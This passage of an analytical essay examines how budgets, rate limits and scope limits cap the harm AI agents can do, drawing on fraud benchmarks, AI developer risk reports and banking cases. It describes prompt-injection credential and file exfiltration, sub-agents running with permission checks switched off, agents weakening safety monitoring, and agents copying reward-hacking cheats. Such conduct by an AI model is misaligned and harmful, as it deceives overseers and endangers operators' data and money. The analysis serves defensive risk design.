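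Ghosh's budget restarts with each session. If the wallet ran one session a day, the guard would allow up to $300,000 of unexplained loss over 60 days. If an attacker could make the agent start new sessions at will, the guard wouldn't limit daily losses. The operator therefore needs to control when sessions start and how many can run each day.

Honest transactions also use up the budget, because fees and small price movements count as unexplained losses. Ghosh ran five sessions of 40 honest transactions each, with market prices brought back into line after every trade. The budget ran out in three of the sessions, after 23 to 31 transactions. Of the 200 transactions, 183 passed, and the budget caused nine of the 17 refusals.

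Ghosh suggests giving larger budgets to wallets that trade more. This would interrupt honest work less often, but an attacker could raise the limit by making the agent trade more. If the budget were 1% of trading volume, the permitted loss would grow by $1,000 for every $100,000 traded, with no fixed maximum. To cap the loss in a session, the operator would have to set the expected volume in advance.

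### Which frauds detectors find

A budget limits losses without identifying their cause. In *Agentic Commerce Bench*, Srivastava and Paul (2026) measured how often software could identify fraud against agents that pay through x402. Both work for Gordon AI, which sells such software, and they tested their own detectors.

Each simulated session was a sequence of one agent's actions, with prices taken from 1,647 real service operations and failure rates from 1,068 real payments. Some sessions included one of 20 types of fraud. The detectors' thresholds were set using only honest sessions, so that no more than 10% of such sessions would need review. In the test, the detectors flagged 6.5% of honest sessions.

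| Type of session | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Same payment submitted again | 96% |
| Payment over the agent's limit | 90% |
| Payments that gradually increase | 89% |
| Large payment split into smaller ones | 53% |
| Fees added in stages | 43% |
| Unusually frequent payments | 11% |
| Honest session | 6.5% |
| Overcharging by a genuine seller | 3% |
| Payments rotated among recipients | 0% |

The detectors flagged the frauds in eight of the 20 classes no more often than they flagged honest sessions. Each class had only about 30 sessions, so most of the figures could be off by up to 19 percentage points. That margin is too small to explain the gap between 90% and 3%, but the 11% for frequent payments may not differ from the rate for honest sessions.

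Overcharging is hard to detect because honest prices can also differ from the quoted price. In the clean traffic, 14.6% of purchases cost more than 1.15 times the quoted price, and the highest ratio was 2.1. The dishonest sellers charged between 1.15 and 1.7 times the quoted price, which is within that range. Checking their identity didn't help because they were who they claimed to be, and they delivered what the agent had ordered.

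Velocity checks may still be useful despite the low rate for frequent payments. The detectors estimated what was unusual for each agent, but a fixed limit needs no such estimate. A rolling total counts split payments and payments to different recipients in full. Neither a fixed limit nor a rolling total would stop a genuine seller from overcharging below the limit.

General security tools are poor substitutes for payment checks. Srivastava and Paul tested garak, a scanner that looks for attempts to make AI models ignore their rules, on the sentence "I'll split this into three payments to stay under the per-transaction limit". Garak scored this zero, although it did detect a conventional attack. An AI model acting as judge scored the same sentence 0.95, but on a wider set of examples the judge caught only 26% of suspicious reasoning and wrongly flagged 13% of honest reasoning.

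Simple mistakes were much easier to find. About a fifth of payments in the simulation failed, and some agents paid twice when they retried. The detectors flagged 99% of sessions in which an agent lost money this way without any fraud.

The vendor's choice of detectors and settings affects all these results. A stronger system might do better. But the frauds in the benchmark followed fixed patterns, so attackers who adapted to the detectors could succeed more often.

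### The cost of reviewing a tiny payment

A flag helps only if somebody acts on it, and the payments here were often too small to justify a person's time. The median payment in Gordon AI's production data was $0.007, less than a cent. Srivastava and Paul assume that a human review costs $1, so reviewing one median payment costs

$1 / $0.007 ≈ 143 times the amount at stake.

In the test traffic, running the detectors and reviewing their flags cost more than seven times the value of the payments they protected. Even if each review cost only 10 cents, the total would be 1.3 times the value of the payments.

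Srivastava and Paul estimate that the system breaks even when the median payment is about five cents. At 50 cents, the cost falls to 30% of the payments' value, and most of that is fraud the detectors miss. The cost of review is therefore no obstacle for an agent that orders $100 of office supplies at a time.

The detectors found 26% of attacks overall when they could flag 1% of honest sessions for review, and 69% when they could flag 20%. For payments of less than a cent, Srivastava and Paul suggest reviewing an agent once enough evidence has accumulated, rather than reviewing each payment.

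### Budgets for the losses that detectors miss

A seller that overcharges an agent by 30% would usually escape Srivastava and Paul's detectors. But an agent paying from a wallet that holds $50 can't lose more than $50 before the next top-up. In Ghosh's experiment, the session budget likewise stopped the drain without identifying it as an attack. Srivastava and Paul didn't test a budget, so its effect on the frauds they studied is inferred from arithmetic.

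The budget also has to count every payment that could cause a loss. If an approved supplier charges a Proof-Gated Signing wallet $1,300 for goods worth $1,000, the guard treats the whole $1,300 as an explained payment, so the $300 overcharge uses none of the $5,000 budget. Only the separate cap on payments to that supplier limits the overcharge, and the caps in Ghosh's experiment were $10,000 and $20,000. A prepaid balance limits all spending, including overcharges.

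Ghosh excluded approved payments because a trading wallet that paid a $15,000 invoice would otherwise exhaust its budget on a legitimate expense. An operator could keep the small budget for unexplained losses, to limit the damage from bad trades, and add a larger budget for all spending, to limit how much the agent could pay dishonest or unnecessary suppliers.

A prepaid wallet also makes review more affordable. A $20 balance covers about 2,900 payments of $0.007. A $1 review of every payment would cost 143 times the payment itself, while a $1 review before each top-up costs 5% of the balance. But $1 pays for little scrutiny of 2,900 payments, and any overcharging the reviewer misses can continue after the top-up.

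## Can harms other than lost money be capped?

A prepaid balance of $50 limits the loss to $50 because each dollar an agent spends costs its owner at most about a dollar. An agent that writes code, sends messages, handles data or runs experiments has no such balance. Its operator can count its actions, but one action may do thousands of times as much harm as another.

### Harm per action

Let n be the number of actions an agent can take before someone stops it, and H the greatest harm that any one of them can do. Then

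L ≤ n × H.

A rate limit keeps n to at most b + rD, where b and r are now counted in actions. For payments, the transaction cap also fixes H. For other actions, someone has to work out the most harm one action could do, and if they can't, the inequality doesn't limit the harm.

Suppose a company has 500,000 customers and loses $200 for each one whose data it exposes. One of its agents emails customers and can access only one customer's record at a time, so its worst email would send that record to a stranger and cost $200. Another agent changes the code of the company's website. Most mistakes there cost little, but one change could remove the login check and expose every customer's data, costing $100 million.

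| Actions before someone stops the agent | Greatest loss from emails | Greatest loss from code changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $200,000 | $100 million |
| 100 | $20,000 | $100 million |
| 1 | $200 | $100 million |

The inequality caps the harm from 1,000 code changes at $100 billion, but $100 million is a fair maximum because exposing the same customers twice adds little harm. A single change can do that much harm, so a rate limit on code changes is almost useless against it.

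A good track record doesn't establish H either. Even if 10,000 past changes caused nothing worse than a $500 fault, the next one could remove the login check.

The $200 figure for an email also depends on what the agent can access. If it could attach the whole customer database, one email could do as much damage as the worst code change. If it could write to a mailing list, the company would have to count recipients instead of messages.

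When an agent takes several kinds of action, each kind needs its own H, and the total bound is the sum of the bounds for each kind. If an agent can send 1,000 emails that each do at most $200 of damage, and publish five public notices that each do at most $20,000, it can do at most $300,000 of damage.

Some harms have no obvious maximum. An agent that runs experiments might use $50 of computing time on each, which is easy to cap, but a false result could persuade a developer that a dangerous model is safe. In its Risk Report of February 2026, Anthropic argues that its security and monitoring would probably stop Claude Opus 4.6 from causing a catastrophe through a few acts of sabotage. A footnote adds that this argument doesn't directly cover diffuse misconduct, such as deliberately doing slightly worse safety research. For that, Anthropic relies mainly on its evidence that the model has no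 such goals.

### Restricting what one action can do

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* separates the likelihood of a failure from its "blast radius", the damage it could do. Better training has reduced the likelihood, but the possible damage grows as agents gain abilities and access. A year earlier, Anthropic would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. It now grants that access routinely because its developers get more done with it.

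Scope limits reduce H by removing some of the things an agent could do. Each leaves other harms possible:

| Scope limit | What it prevents | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access to a database | Changing or deleting records | Disclosing records |
| Access to one folder | Damage to other files | Damage inside the folder |
| Permission to write but not delete | Deleting files | Filling files with wrong data |
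| Approved recipients only | Sending data to strangers | Sending the wrong data to an approved recipient |
| No access to the login code | Removing the login check | Faults in the rest of the website |

Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, applies limits like these to folders. It can have read-only permission for a folder's files, permission to read and change them, or permission to change them but not delete any. It runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can access only the folders the user has selected.

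Tests before release reduce H only for faults that they always catch. For example, the company could run an automatic test that requests a customer's record without logging in, and block any release that returns the record. This would catch a missing login check, but not code that emails the records to somebody. If the tests can miss a fault, they make harm from it less likely but don't reduce H.

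Releasing a change to a few customers first can lower H further. If the company starts with 1% of its customers, a fault exposes 5,000 people and costs $1 million instead of $100 million. The harm stays this small only if someone finds the fault before the change reaches everyone else. An agent with a harmful goal could write code that does nothing unusual until a date when all 500,000 customers have it.

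Scope limits can also replace some human approvals. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approved about 93% of its permission requests, and Anthropic saw approval fatigue within weeks. Anthropic then confined the agent to a restricted area, where it could change files in its workspace but had no network access by default, and permission requests fell by 84%.

A scope limit works only while something enforces it. In July, Anthropic disclosed that a misconfigured test environment had let Claude models reach the internet. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by the security blog ai.rud.is on Anthropic's report, describes another failure. An Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions caused the agent to create sub-agents with their permission checks switched off, and one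 of them deleted a large number of computing jobs.

No automatic monitor covered these agents, so Anthropic learned of the problem from the deletion itself. It believes the sub-agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but it has no record to confirm this. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the sub-agents from skipping the checks.

### Slowing the theft of a model

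A rate limit can work against the theft of an AI model's weights without anyone putting a price on an action. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. The limit can work because the file is very large and a thief needs nearly all of it.

According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, the company limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, and its security systems can block traffic when they detect unusually heavy use. The company aims to set the limit so low that even an attacker who has taken over much of its network would find it very difficult to copy the weights before anyone notices.

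The time a thief needs is the size of the file divided by the permitted rate. Anthropic's February report describes the weights as "multi-terabyte" but gives neither an exact size nor the limit. These are the times for a file of two terabytes, or 2,000 billion bytes, and for an access key of 100 bytes:

| Permitted outgoing rate | Time to copy the weights | Time to copy the key |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes | Less than a millisecond |
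| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours | Less than a millisecond |
| 100 megabits a second | 1.9 days | Less than a millisecond |
| 10 megabits a second | 19 days | Less than a millisecond |
| 1 megabit a second | 6 months | Less than a millisecond |

To prevent the theft, the company has to recognise it before the copy is complete. If S is the size of the file, the limit must satisfy

b + r × D < S.

With no burst allowance, a limit just under 185 megabits a second is low enough if detection takes one day, but the limit must be about 3 megabits a second if detection takes 60 days.

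This is a better guarantee than the same inequality gives for money. A thief who takes $1,000 a day has $30,000 after 30 days, but one who has copied half of a model's weights in that time has a file that probably doesn't work, so a company that stops the copying then may lose almost nothing. The guarantee still needs a maximum for D, because a thief whom nobody notices will eventually get the whole file.

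A thief could shorten the time by storing each number less precisely, which would shrink the file to a quarter of its size and cut 19 days to less than five. A limit on each connection would also be too weak if the thief could open ten, so the company has to limit the total across all connections.

It is hard to keep the total amount of data leaving a company's systems low, because a model's answers to customers have to leave too. A patient thief could hide small pieces of the weights among those answers without causing an unusual peak in traffic. Anthropic reports that introducing limits on outgoing data forced it to learn how data was leaving its systems, which also helped it detect and respond to attacks.

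Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the full report on these measures, calls the limits preliminary and experimental. They work alongside dual control, under which an employee must give a reason and get a second person's approval for temporary access to the weights. The measures as a whole are meant to stop criminals, corporate spies and ordinary insiders, but not the most capable state attackers or insiders who already have access to systems that process the weights.

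According to ai.rud.is, the August 2026 report still listed outgoing-data limits among its ten security controls. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without saying which. Outsiders therefore can't calculate how long a theft would take or compare that with how quickly Anthropic would notice.

The strictest version of the limit is zero, which would mean keeping the weights on air-gapped networks that have no connection to outside systems. Anthropic suggested in its 2025 report that it might eventually have to do this. In May 2026, it wrote in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that it doubted isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would slow its work, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments in the near future. It had put less effort into the physical security that an isolated site would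 also need.

### Secrets a few bytes long

No useful data limit protects the key in the table. To delay the theft of 100 bytes by a day, the company would have to limit outgoing data to 100 bytes a day, or about 100 characters of English text.

In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tested how easily credentials could be stolen through Claude Code. The researcher emailed a colleague a routine-looking request to run a prompt in it. One of the set-up steps in the prompt was to read the file containing the colleague's cloud-computing credentials, encode it and send it to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic's defences within the model had nothing suspicious to detect, because the instructions came from the user.

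Anthropic concludes that only restrictions on the agent's environment would have worked, by preventing it from opening the credentials file or contacting the outside address. Blocking access to the file is the stronger restriction, because an agent that knows a key can hide it in any message it is allowed to send, including one to an approved recipient.

Approving a destination can also permit more than the operator intended. Claude Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to work, so its list of permitted addresses included them. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could give Claude hidden instructions and the attacker's access key. Claude then used that key to upload the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account, and the filter allowed the upload because the address was on the list.

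Anthropic fixed this by accepting only requests that carry the virtual machine's own session key. That key has fewer permissions than the user's, and Anthropic can cancel it separately. Short-lived keys with few permissions reduce H even if one is stolen, because the thief can do less with it and has less time.

### Low stakes and retraining

If no single action can do much harm, a developer might be able to let an agent make mistakes and then train it to stop making them. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, describes this idea in *Low stakes alignment*. He considers the stakes low when no handful of decisions matters much, and only the system's average behaviour matters over a period much longer than the developer needs to collect new data and retrain it.

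Christiano's formal version uses two quantities. The first, ρ, is the most that one decision can change the outcome, assuming that the system makes good decisions from then on. The second, k, is the number of decisions the system makes before its developer can retrain it on the results. The goal is for the total shortfall over T decisions, compared with a system that always does what its developers want, to satisfy

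shortfall ≤ C × ρ × k × √T,

where C is a constant. With 100 times as many decisions, the permitted shortfall is only ten times as large, so the average shortfall per decision falls by 90%.

ρ × k, which corresponds to n × H, is the most damage the system can do before retraining. For the email agent, with 1,000 emails between training rounds, this limit is $200,000. For the coding agent, ρ alone is $100 million. Christiano notes that the bound is meaningful only if ρ × k is small compared with everything at stake.

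The argument that retraining is enough has three steps:

1. Replace the system's decisions with ideal ones, one at a time. The total shortfall is the sum of the differences that these replacements make.
2. Train the system to reduce those differences, using the decisions it actually faces. When circumstances change, it will make mistakes for a while, but each costs little and the new data correct it.
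3. Apply a standard result from the theory of online learning, in which a system learns as it works. For simple models, whose training error has a single valley, the sum grows no faster than √T.

Neural networks don't meet the condition in the third step. Christiano still expects a similar result for them and considers the experiments so far broadly consistent with this, but he offers no proof.

The second step also assumes that the developer can score each decision correctly. If the purchasing agent pays $5 too much and the invoice looks normal, the developer may score the purchase as a success, and retraining could reinforce the overpaying. For such errors, the relevant delay is the time to detect the error plus the time to retrain.

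Christiano recognises that even in a world where every large change took thousands of small steps, AI could cause great trouble if people didn't understand the steps. The situation could "deteriorate in a thousand tiny pieces". He therefore offers the low-stakes case as an easier part of the alignment problem. Developers would still need a way to score decisions well, and a separate solution for catastrophes.

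### Can limits make the stakes low?

Scope limits lower ρ, and a rate limit lowers the number of decisions before retraining. A company that retrains its email agent every week and permits 1,000 emails a week meets Christiano's condition, as long as a $200,000 loss is small for the company. But the condition also requires the world's AI systems to be unable to seize resources or corrupt their own training quickly, and a company's limits apply only to its own agents.

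Stakes can be low even when actions are irreversible, as long as each one does little harm. Nobody can unsend an email, but the worst one does only $200 of damage. Actions that are both irreversible and very harmful are the problem, because retraining the agent afterwards doesn't undo them.

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), US Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, calculate expected harm as the probability of a harmful action times its severity times its blast radius. They prove that neither detection nor reversal can keep catastrophic irreversible harm within a set limit, so only prevention can.

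The proof assumes that a review can't intercept the irreversible action. This is true of a message that is sent as soon as the agent writes it, but not of an action that waits for approval, as under delayed settlement. An operator can therefore hold some actions for review, but has to remove the agent's ability to perform the rest.

Some harms grow after the action that caused them. For example, other programmers may copy a faulty piece of code into their own work. Suppose an agent does $10 of harm a day and each day's harm grows by 5% a day until someone finds it. After D days, the total is

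10 × (1.05^D − 1) / 0.05.

| Time to detection | Total if harm doesn't grow | Total if harm grows by 5% a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | $300 | $660 |
| 60 days | $600 | $3,500 |
| 120 days | $1,200 | $70,000 |

Doubling the delay from 60 to 120 days multiplies the loss by 20. A rate limit of $10 a day still caps new harm, but the total no longer rises in proportion to time. To use n × H here, the operator must set H to the harm an action will have done by the time someone repairs it, which depends on D.

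An agent could also loosen its own limits with an action that looks harmless, such as changing a setting from 100 emails a day to 10,000. Christiano defines ρ on the assumption that the system behaves well after each decision, and a well-behaved agent would do no harm with the larger allowance. The change therefore adds almost nothing to the shortfall when it happens, but it increases the damage that later decisions can do. The bound holds only if ρ and k cover everything that might become possible later.

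An operator can reduce this risk by keeping the settings, and the code that enforces them, out of the agent's reach. Anthropic requires extra reviews for some changes to its security code. It also uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files, so it has to separate sensitive files from routine ones correctly.

An agent can gain the same influence without changing any settings. If the company doubles the email agent's limit after every three months without a recognised problem, a limit of 100 emails a day becomes 25,600 after two years. A worst-case calculation has to use the highest limit the agent could reach through good behaviour.

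### Repairing harm afterwards

If an operator can undo some of the harm, the amount recovered, R, is no longer zero. Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how well AI agents repair damage on a computer in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*. In one scenario, an agent has posted a spreadsheet of sensitive employee information in a public chat channel. A good repair means deleting the message, checking who still has access, posting the file in the right channel and telling the people affected.

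The researchers asked 20 people with programming skills to compare repair plans and explain their choices. They used the answers to draw up eight criteria, including speed, likelihood of success and avoidance of new harm. They then collected 1,130 comparisons from 230 people, who tended to prefer quick, narrowly targeted repairs to thorough ones. But pairs of people who judged the same plans agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance.

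Li and colleagues built two systems on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each wrote ten repair plans, chose one and carried it out. The first used another AI model to choose the plan by applying the eight criteria, and the second used a small model trained on the 1,130 comparisons.

They tested both systems, and Claude without any such help, on 50 tasks that included exposed data, lost files and malicious programs. The agent had either 15 or 50 steps to complete each repair. Human judges then compared the results in pairs:

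| System | Rating compared with Claude alone | Estimated share of comparisons won against Claude alone |
|---|---|---|
| Plan chosen with the eight criteria | +75 points | 61% |
| Plan chosen by the trained model | +120 points | 67% |

The advantage was clearest when the agent had only 15 steps. But the ratings measure which repair people preferred, not how much harm each repair removed, so an operator can't use them to set R. If ten colleagues have already read the spreadsheet, they will still know what it contained after even the best repair.

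The tests also began after someone had recognised the harm, and Li and colleagues assume a perfect detector. A better repair plan does nothing about slow misconduct until somebody finds it, and they acknowledge that some damage is irreversible. If the agent caused the harm on purpose, the operator shouldn't trust the same agent, or a copy of it, to repair the damage.

Backups that the agent can't alter are a safer basis for R. Suppose the company copies its customer records every night and keeps each copy for 30 days. If an agent starts to corrupt a few records a day and someone notices after 20 days, the company still has a clean copy, though restoring it may erase 20 days of legitimate changes. If nobody notices for 60 days, every remaining copy contains corrupted records. The company can count on a full restoration only if it keeps its copies for longer than detection could take.

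## Do the limits still hold across many agents and under pressure?

A company that can repair the damage from one agent may not cope with thousands misbehaving at once. Suppose it runs 10,000 agents and lets each spend $50 a day. If they all misspend their full allowance for 60 days, the loss is

10,000 × $50 × 60 = $30 million.

No agent exceeds its limit at any point, and if agents, accounts or sessions can multiply, nothing caps the total.

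### Limits that agents share

A shared limit adds up the spending of many agents. If the 10,000 agents work for 100 departments, the company could keep the $50 limit and add one of these:

| Shared limit | Most the agents can misspend in 60 days | If the number of agents doubles |
|---|---|---|
| None | $30 million | $60 million |
| $2,000 a day for each department | $12 million | $12 million |
| $5,000 a day to each supplier | $300,000 per supplier | $300,000 per supplier |
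| $100,000 a day for the whole company | $6 million | $6 million |

The per-supplier limit helps most when a fraudster tricks many agents into paying the same account. Without it, 10,000 agents could send that account $500,000 a day. But the limit doesn't lower the total if the money can go to 100 or more suppliers.

A shared limit can be far below the sum of the individual ones because honest agents rarely all need their full allowance on the same day. If they spend $8 a day on average, $100,000 covers the normal total of $80,000. But misspending by some agents can use up the money that others need. Keeping the individual limit reduces this risk, since it would take 2,000 agents spending $50 each to exhaust the company's allowance.

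A limit on total spending also holds only if every payment is checked against the same running total. *EP Bounded Capabilities* (Schrock, 2026), a draft internet standard, proposes a permission that would let an agent buy supplies up to a total sum until an expiry date, without approval for each purchase. Schrock doesn't claim that it prevents double spending between separate systems or offline. If two such systems each honour the same $500 permission without contacting each other, the agent can spend $1,000. An operator that can't connect the systems could set a $250 limit on each, but then the agent couldn't make a $300 purchase through either.

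Agents can also get round a limit by renewing each other's allowances. *Bounded Loops* describes workflows in which a failed step can send work back to an earlier step, which then gets all its attempts back. If each step has its own allowance for such repairs, two steps can restore each other for ever. The paper's solution is one repair allowance, R, for the whole workflow, which gives

total attempts ≤ (1 + R) × the sum of the attempts allowed for each step.

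With three steps of ten attempts each and two repairs in all, the maximum is 90 attempts.

### Split deposits and money mules

Banks have long dealt with customers who split a sum to stay below a threshold. US banks must report cash transactions over $10,000. FFIEC's *Appendix G*, part of a manual for US bank examiners, defines structuring as arranging transactions to avoid these reports, whether alone or with other people, at one bank or several. Structuring is still among the suspected crimes that banks report most often.

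The threshold triggers a report and doesn't block the deposit, but it raises the same question about which transactions to add together. According to FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, a bank must combine one day's cash deposits across all its branches if it knows they are by or for the same person. Three such deposits of $4,000 at three branches count as $12,000.

The daily count misses a customer who deposits $9,900 on Monday and $9,900 on Wednesday. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime unit, says the bank doesn't have to add these deposits together, but they still amount to structuring if the customer meant to avoid a report. Banks therefore also have to look for suspicious patterns over longer periods. The amounts alone don't prove structuring, because a shop might take in $9,900 in cash twice in a week.

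Deciding who counts as the same person can be difficult too. Under US guidance, banks presume that separately incorporated companies are independent, even if they have the same owner. A bank can treat them as one if there is evidence otherwise, such as shared staff and a shared address, or one company's account repeatedly paying another's expenses. An operator could group AI agents using similar evidence, such as a common owner, funding account or signing key.

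Criminals can also use money mules, people who let criminals move money through their accounts. Eurojust (2025) describes a group that recruited hundreds of mules to launder the proceeds of an online fraud, with an estimated profit of at least €3 million. Police operations in 2023 identified 10,759 mules and 474 recruiters, or about 23 mules per recruiter, according to the European Banking Federation's *Paper trail ends in jail time for 1013 money mules*. With 23 accounts, a criminal could receive $115,000 a day under a daily limit of $5,000 per payee.

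Each bank sees only its own part of such a network, but the payment system records transfers between all the banks. In *Project Hertha*, the Bank for International Settlements and the Bank of England tested whether analysis across a whole payment system could help find illicit accounts. Finextra reports that it helped participating banks and payment firms find 12% more of these accounts than they would have otherwise. The test used simulated data on 1.8 million accounts and 308 million transactions, so the gain in real use could differ.

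Creating another AI agent can be much easier than recruiting another money mule, so a limit applied to each agent is weak. An operator should also apply limits to each account that supplies or receives the money.

### When agents share a fault

An operator might accept a high worst-case loss because it expects only a few agents ever to misbehave. Whether that is reasonable depends on how closely the agents' failures are linked. If each of the 10,000 agents has a 1% chance of misspending its full $3,000 over 60 days, the expected loss is $300,000.

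If the failures are independent, about 100 agents misbehave, almost always between 70 and 130. The loss is then between $210,000 and $390,000, and a reserve of $500,000 would cover it. But if all the agents run on one model and the 1% is the chance that the model has a fault, either all of them misbehave or none do. The expected loss is still $300,000, but there is a 1% chance of losing $30 million.

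Agents built on the same model share its faults, just as an agent and an approver that is a copy of it do. An update to the model can also change all the agents overnight, and a single instruction planted on a popular website could reach many of them.

Using several models reduces the largest likely loss. If each of four models runs a quarter of the agents, a fault in one costs at most $7.5 million. Assuming their faults are unrelated, the chance that at least one model has a fault rises from 1% to nearly 4%. The company would therefore have smaller losses more often. The worst case remains $30 million, because all four could still fail.

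However, a shared fault can be easier to detect if someone adds up all the agents' purchases. Suppose 1,000 agents each make ten purchases a day, and honest prices vary independently by $20 around the expected figure. The daily total then has a standard error of $2,000. If every agent adds $1 to each purchase, the total is $10,000 too high, or five standard errors, and the company would probably notice on the first day. The CUSUM test took about three years to detect the same overcharge by one agent.

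But if only one of the 1,000 agents overcharges, it adds $10 to a daily total that normally varies by $2,000. A company therefore has to monitor agents individually as well as together. It also has to allow for general price rises, which would look like a shared fault.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also start to misbehave because they have seen others do it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The agent could honestly accept the failure or report the test, or it could break the instructions and cheat by writing code to pass it.

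When Vaid tested agents working alone, only 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, in which the software marked a submission as accepted if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheating marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

If agents in the $30 million example misbehaved at these rates, the company would lose $2.1 million at 7% and $28.2 million at 94%. These figures are only an illustration, because Vaid's agents were writing code, not spending money. Vaid's results don't raise the $30 million bound, which already allows for every agent misbehaving. But they show that a test of agents working alone could greatly underestimate how much of that $30 million a company might lose.

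In the teams' first round, 33% of agents cheated even though the record was still empty and gave them no example to follow. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which explained that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated.

Rejecting the cheat helped, but many agents still cheated. In one experiment an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated themselves. In another, a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced cheating from 96% to 68%. This may be because the record both suggests that cheating is allowed and shows agents how to do it, and a rejection removes only the suggestion. A company could try hiding rejected work from other agents, but Vaid didn't test this.

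To study larger groups, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. The system didn't mark any work as accepted. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Vaid didn't choose at random which agents would cheat, apart from the planted cheaters, so the experiments with planted records are stronger evidence that seeing a cheat causes cheating.

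Warnings from honest agents helped if they came early. After three rounds, 12% of agents were cheating in the networks with warnings and 30% in those without. Once the system had accepted a cheat, though, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

The effect disappeared when the networks moved on to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a smaller experiment, however, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. The difference largely disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

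Models also differed in whether they copied accepted cheats. All the OpenAI models that Vaid tested did, including the one used in most of the experiments. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never did, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Hu and colleagues, whom Vaid cites, found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so Vaid's results don't establish that one company's models are always safer.

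### When the limit itself fails

All these bounds assume that the limits work. Criminals have bypassed card limits, and ABC News reported in October 2026 that OpenAI's agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring in two cases.

*Eight Members Of New York Cell Of Cybercrime Organization Indicted*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York, describes two thefts with prepaid cards. A prepaid card's balance and withdrawal limit should both cap losses. Hackers broke into the companies that processed the card payments, raised the balances and removed the withdrawal limits. Their associates then took about $5 million from cash machines in December 2012, and about $40 million in February 2013, in 36,000 withdrawals over about ten hours. The U.S. Department of Justice later announced sentences for three members of the New York cell.

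The balance and the withdrawal limit failed together because an intruder in the processor's systems could change both. A daily limit on the whole card programme would have helped if the bank had enforced it on computers separate from the processor's and every withdrawal had needed the bank's approval.

The French bank Société Générale had a limit in place, but it applied to a figure that a trader could falsify. *Mission Green* (2008), the bank's internal investigation, explains how the trader, Jérôme Kerviel, hid enormous bets on share prices. His desk's net position, its purchases minus its sales, could carry no more than €125 million of market risk. Kerviel entered fictitious trades that appeared to cancel out the real ones. A real purchase of €49 billion and a fictitious sale of the same size, for example, appear as a net position of zero.

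Kerviel's manager checked the net position against the limit as required. But by January 2008 the real position had reached €49 billion, almost 400 times the limit. The bank lost €6.4 billion when it closed the position, or €4.9 billion after subtracting Kerviel's hidden profits from 2007.

The bank had no check on cancelled trades or on positions with a very large face value. The real trades left other evidence, including €6.2 million in brokerage fees and an unusual cash flow of €1.3 billion around the end of 2007. The bank finally discovered the fraud through a control on a different quantity, the capital it had to hold in case its trading partners failed to pay.

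A purchasing agent could defeat a limit on net spending in a similar way. If the company subtracts refunds from the total, an agent that records $1,000 of false refunds each day can spend $2,000 a day under a $1,000 limit. The company should subtract a refund only when the money reaches its account, and should also limit total purchases before refunds.

### Limits that software didn't enforce

Ordinary programming faults can also make a limit useless. *Token Budgets* uses public reports on 21 software projects to catalogue 63 confirmed cases from 2023 to 2026 in which AI agents overspent on calls to models. In the most expensive case, a user reported about $2,150 of unintended spending. Another user spent $235 in four days.

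None of the overruns in the catalogue was stopped before a user had paid, partly because people seldom report overruns that are stopped before anyone is charged. The projects were also chosen partly because they had such problems, so the cases show that overruns recur in independently developed software but do not show how common they are.

Some operators limited the number of steps an agent could take, assuming this would also limit the cost. In tests with a budget of about half a cent, step limits let spending reach almost 14 times the budget because some models produced much longer and more expensive answers. When software added up the cost after each call, one call could still go over the budget. Reserving the highest possible cost before each call avoided both problems in the tests.

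Shared budgets can also fail when two sub-agents check the balance at the same moment. Each might see $100 and spend $80, for a total of $160. Eleven of the catalogue's 110 entries involve delegation to sub-agents, though the catalogue also includes related design gaps and feature requests. In the paper's reproduction of this fault, an unprotected counter exceeded its budget in all 30 runs, while a counter that made each sub-agent wait its turn never did.

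*Bounded Loops* gives an example from its own software, which runs agents in loops until their work passes a check. All 69 loops in its catalogue had a declared time limit, but the software checked the elapsed time only before each new attempt, so it never interrupted an attempt under way. One loop with a limit of 120 seconds ran for more than 300 before an unrelated limit stopped it. The researchers found the fault only after they had proved that the loops would always finish.

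Enforcing the time limits for the first time revealed a second fault, which was that most of the limits were unworkable. In 65 of the 69 loops, the limit allowed 60 seconds for up to ten attempts, or six seconds each, but real agents took a median of 48 seconds per attempt.

### Exceptions and good records

A limit that works can stop working if people keep making exceptions to it. Long before Kerviel made his largest bets, his manager let him take positions during the day that had nothing to do with his job. Investigators found no formal record of any limit on these positions. In October 2007 his desk exceeded its €125 million limit by €10 million. The risk department reported this by email, Kerviel himself replied, and his manager didn't investigate the cause.

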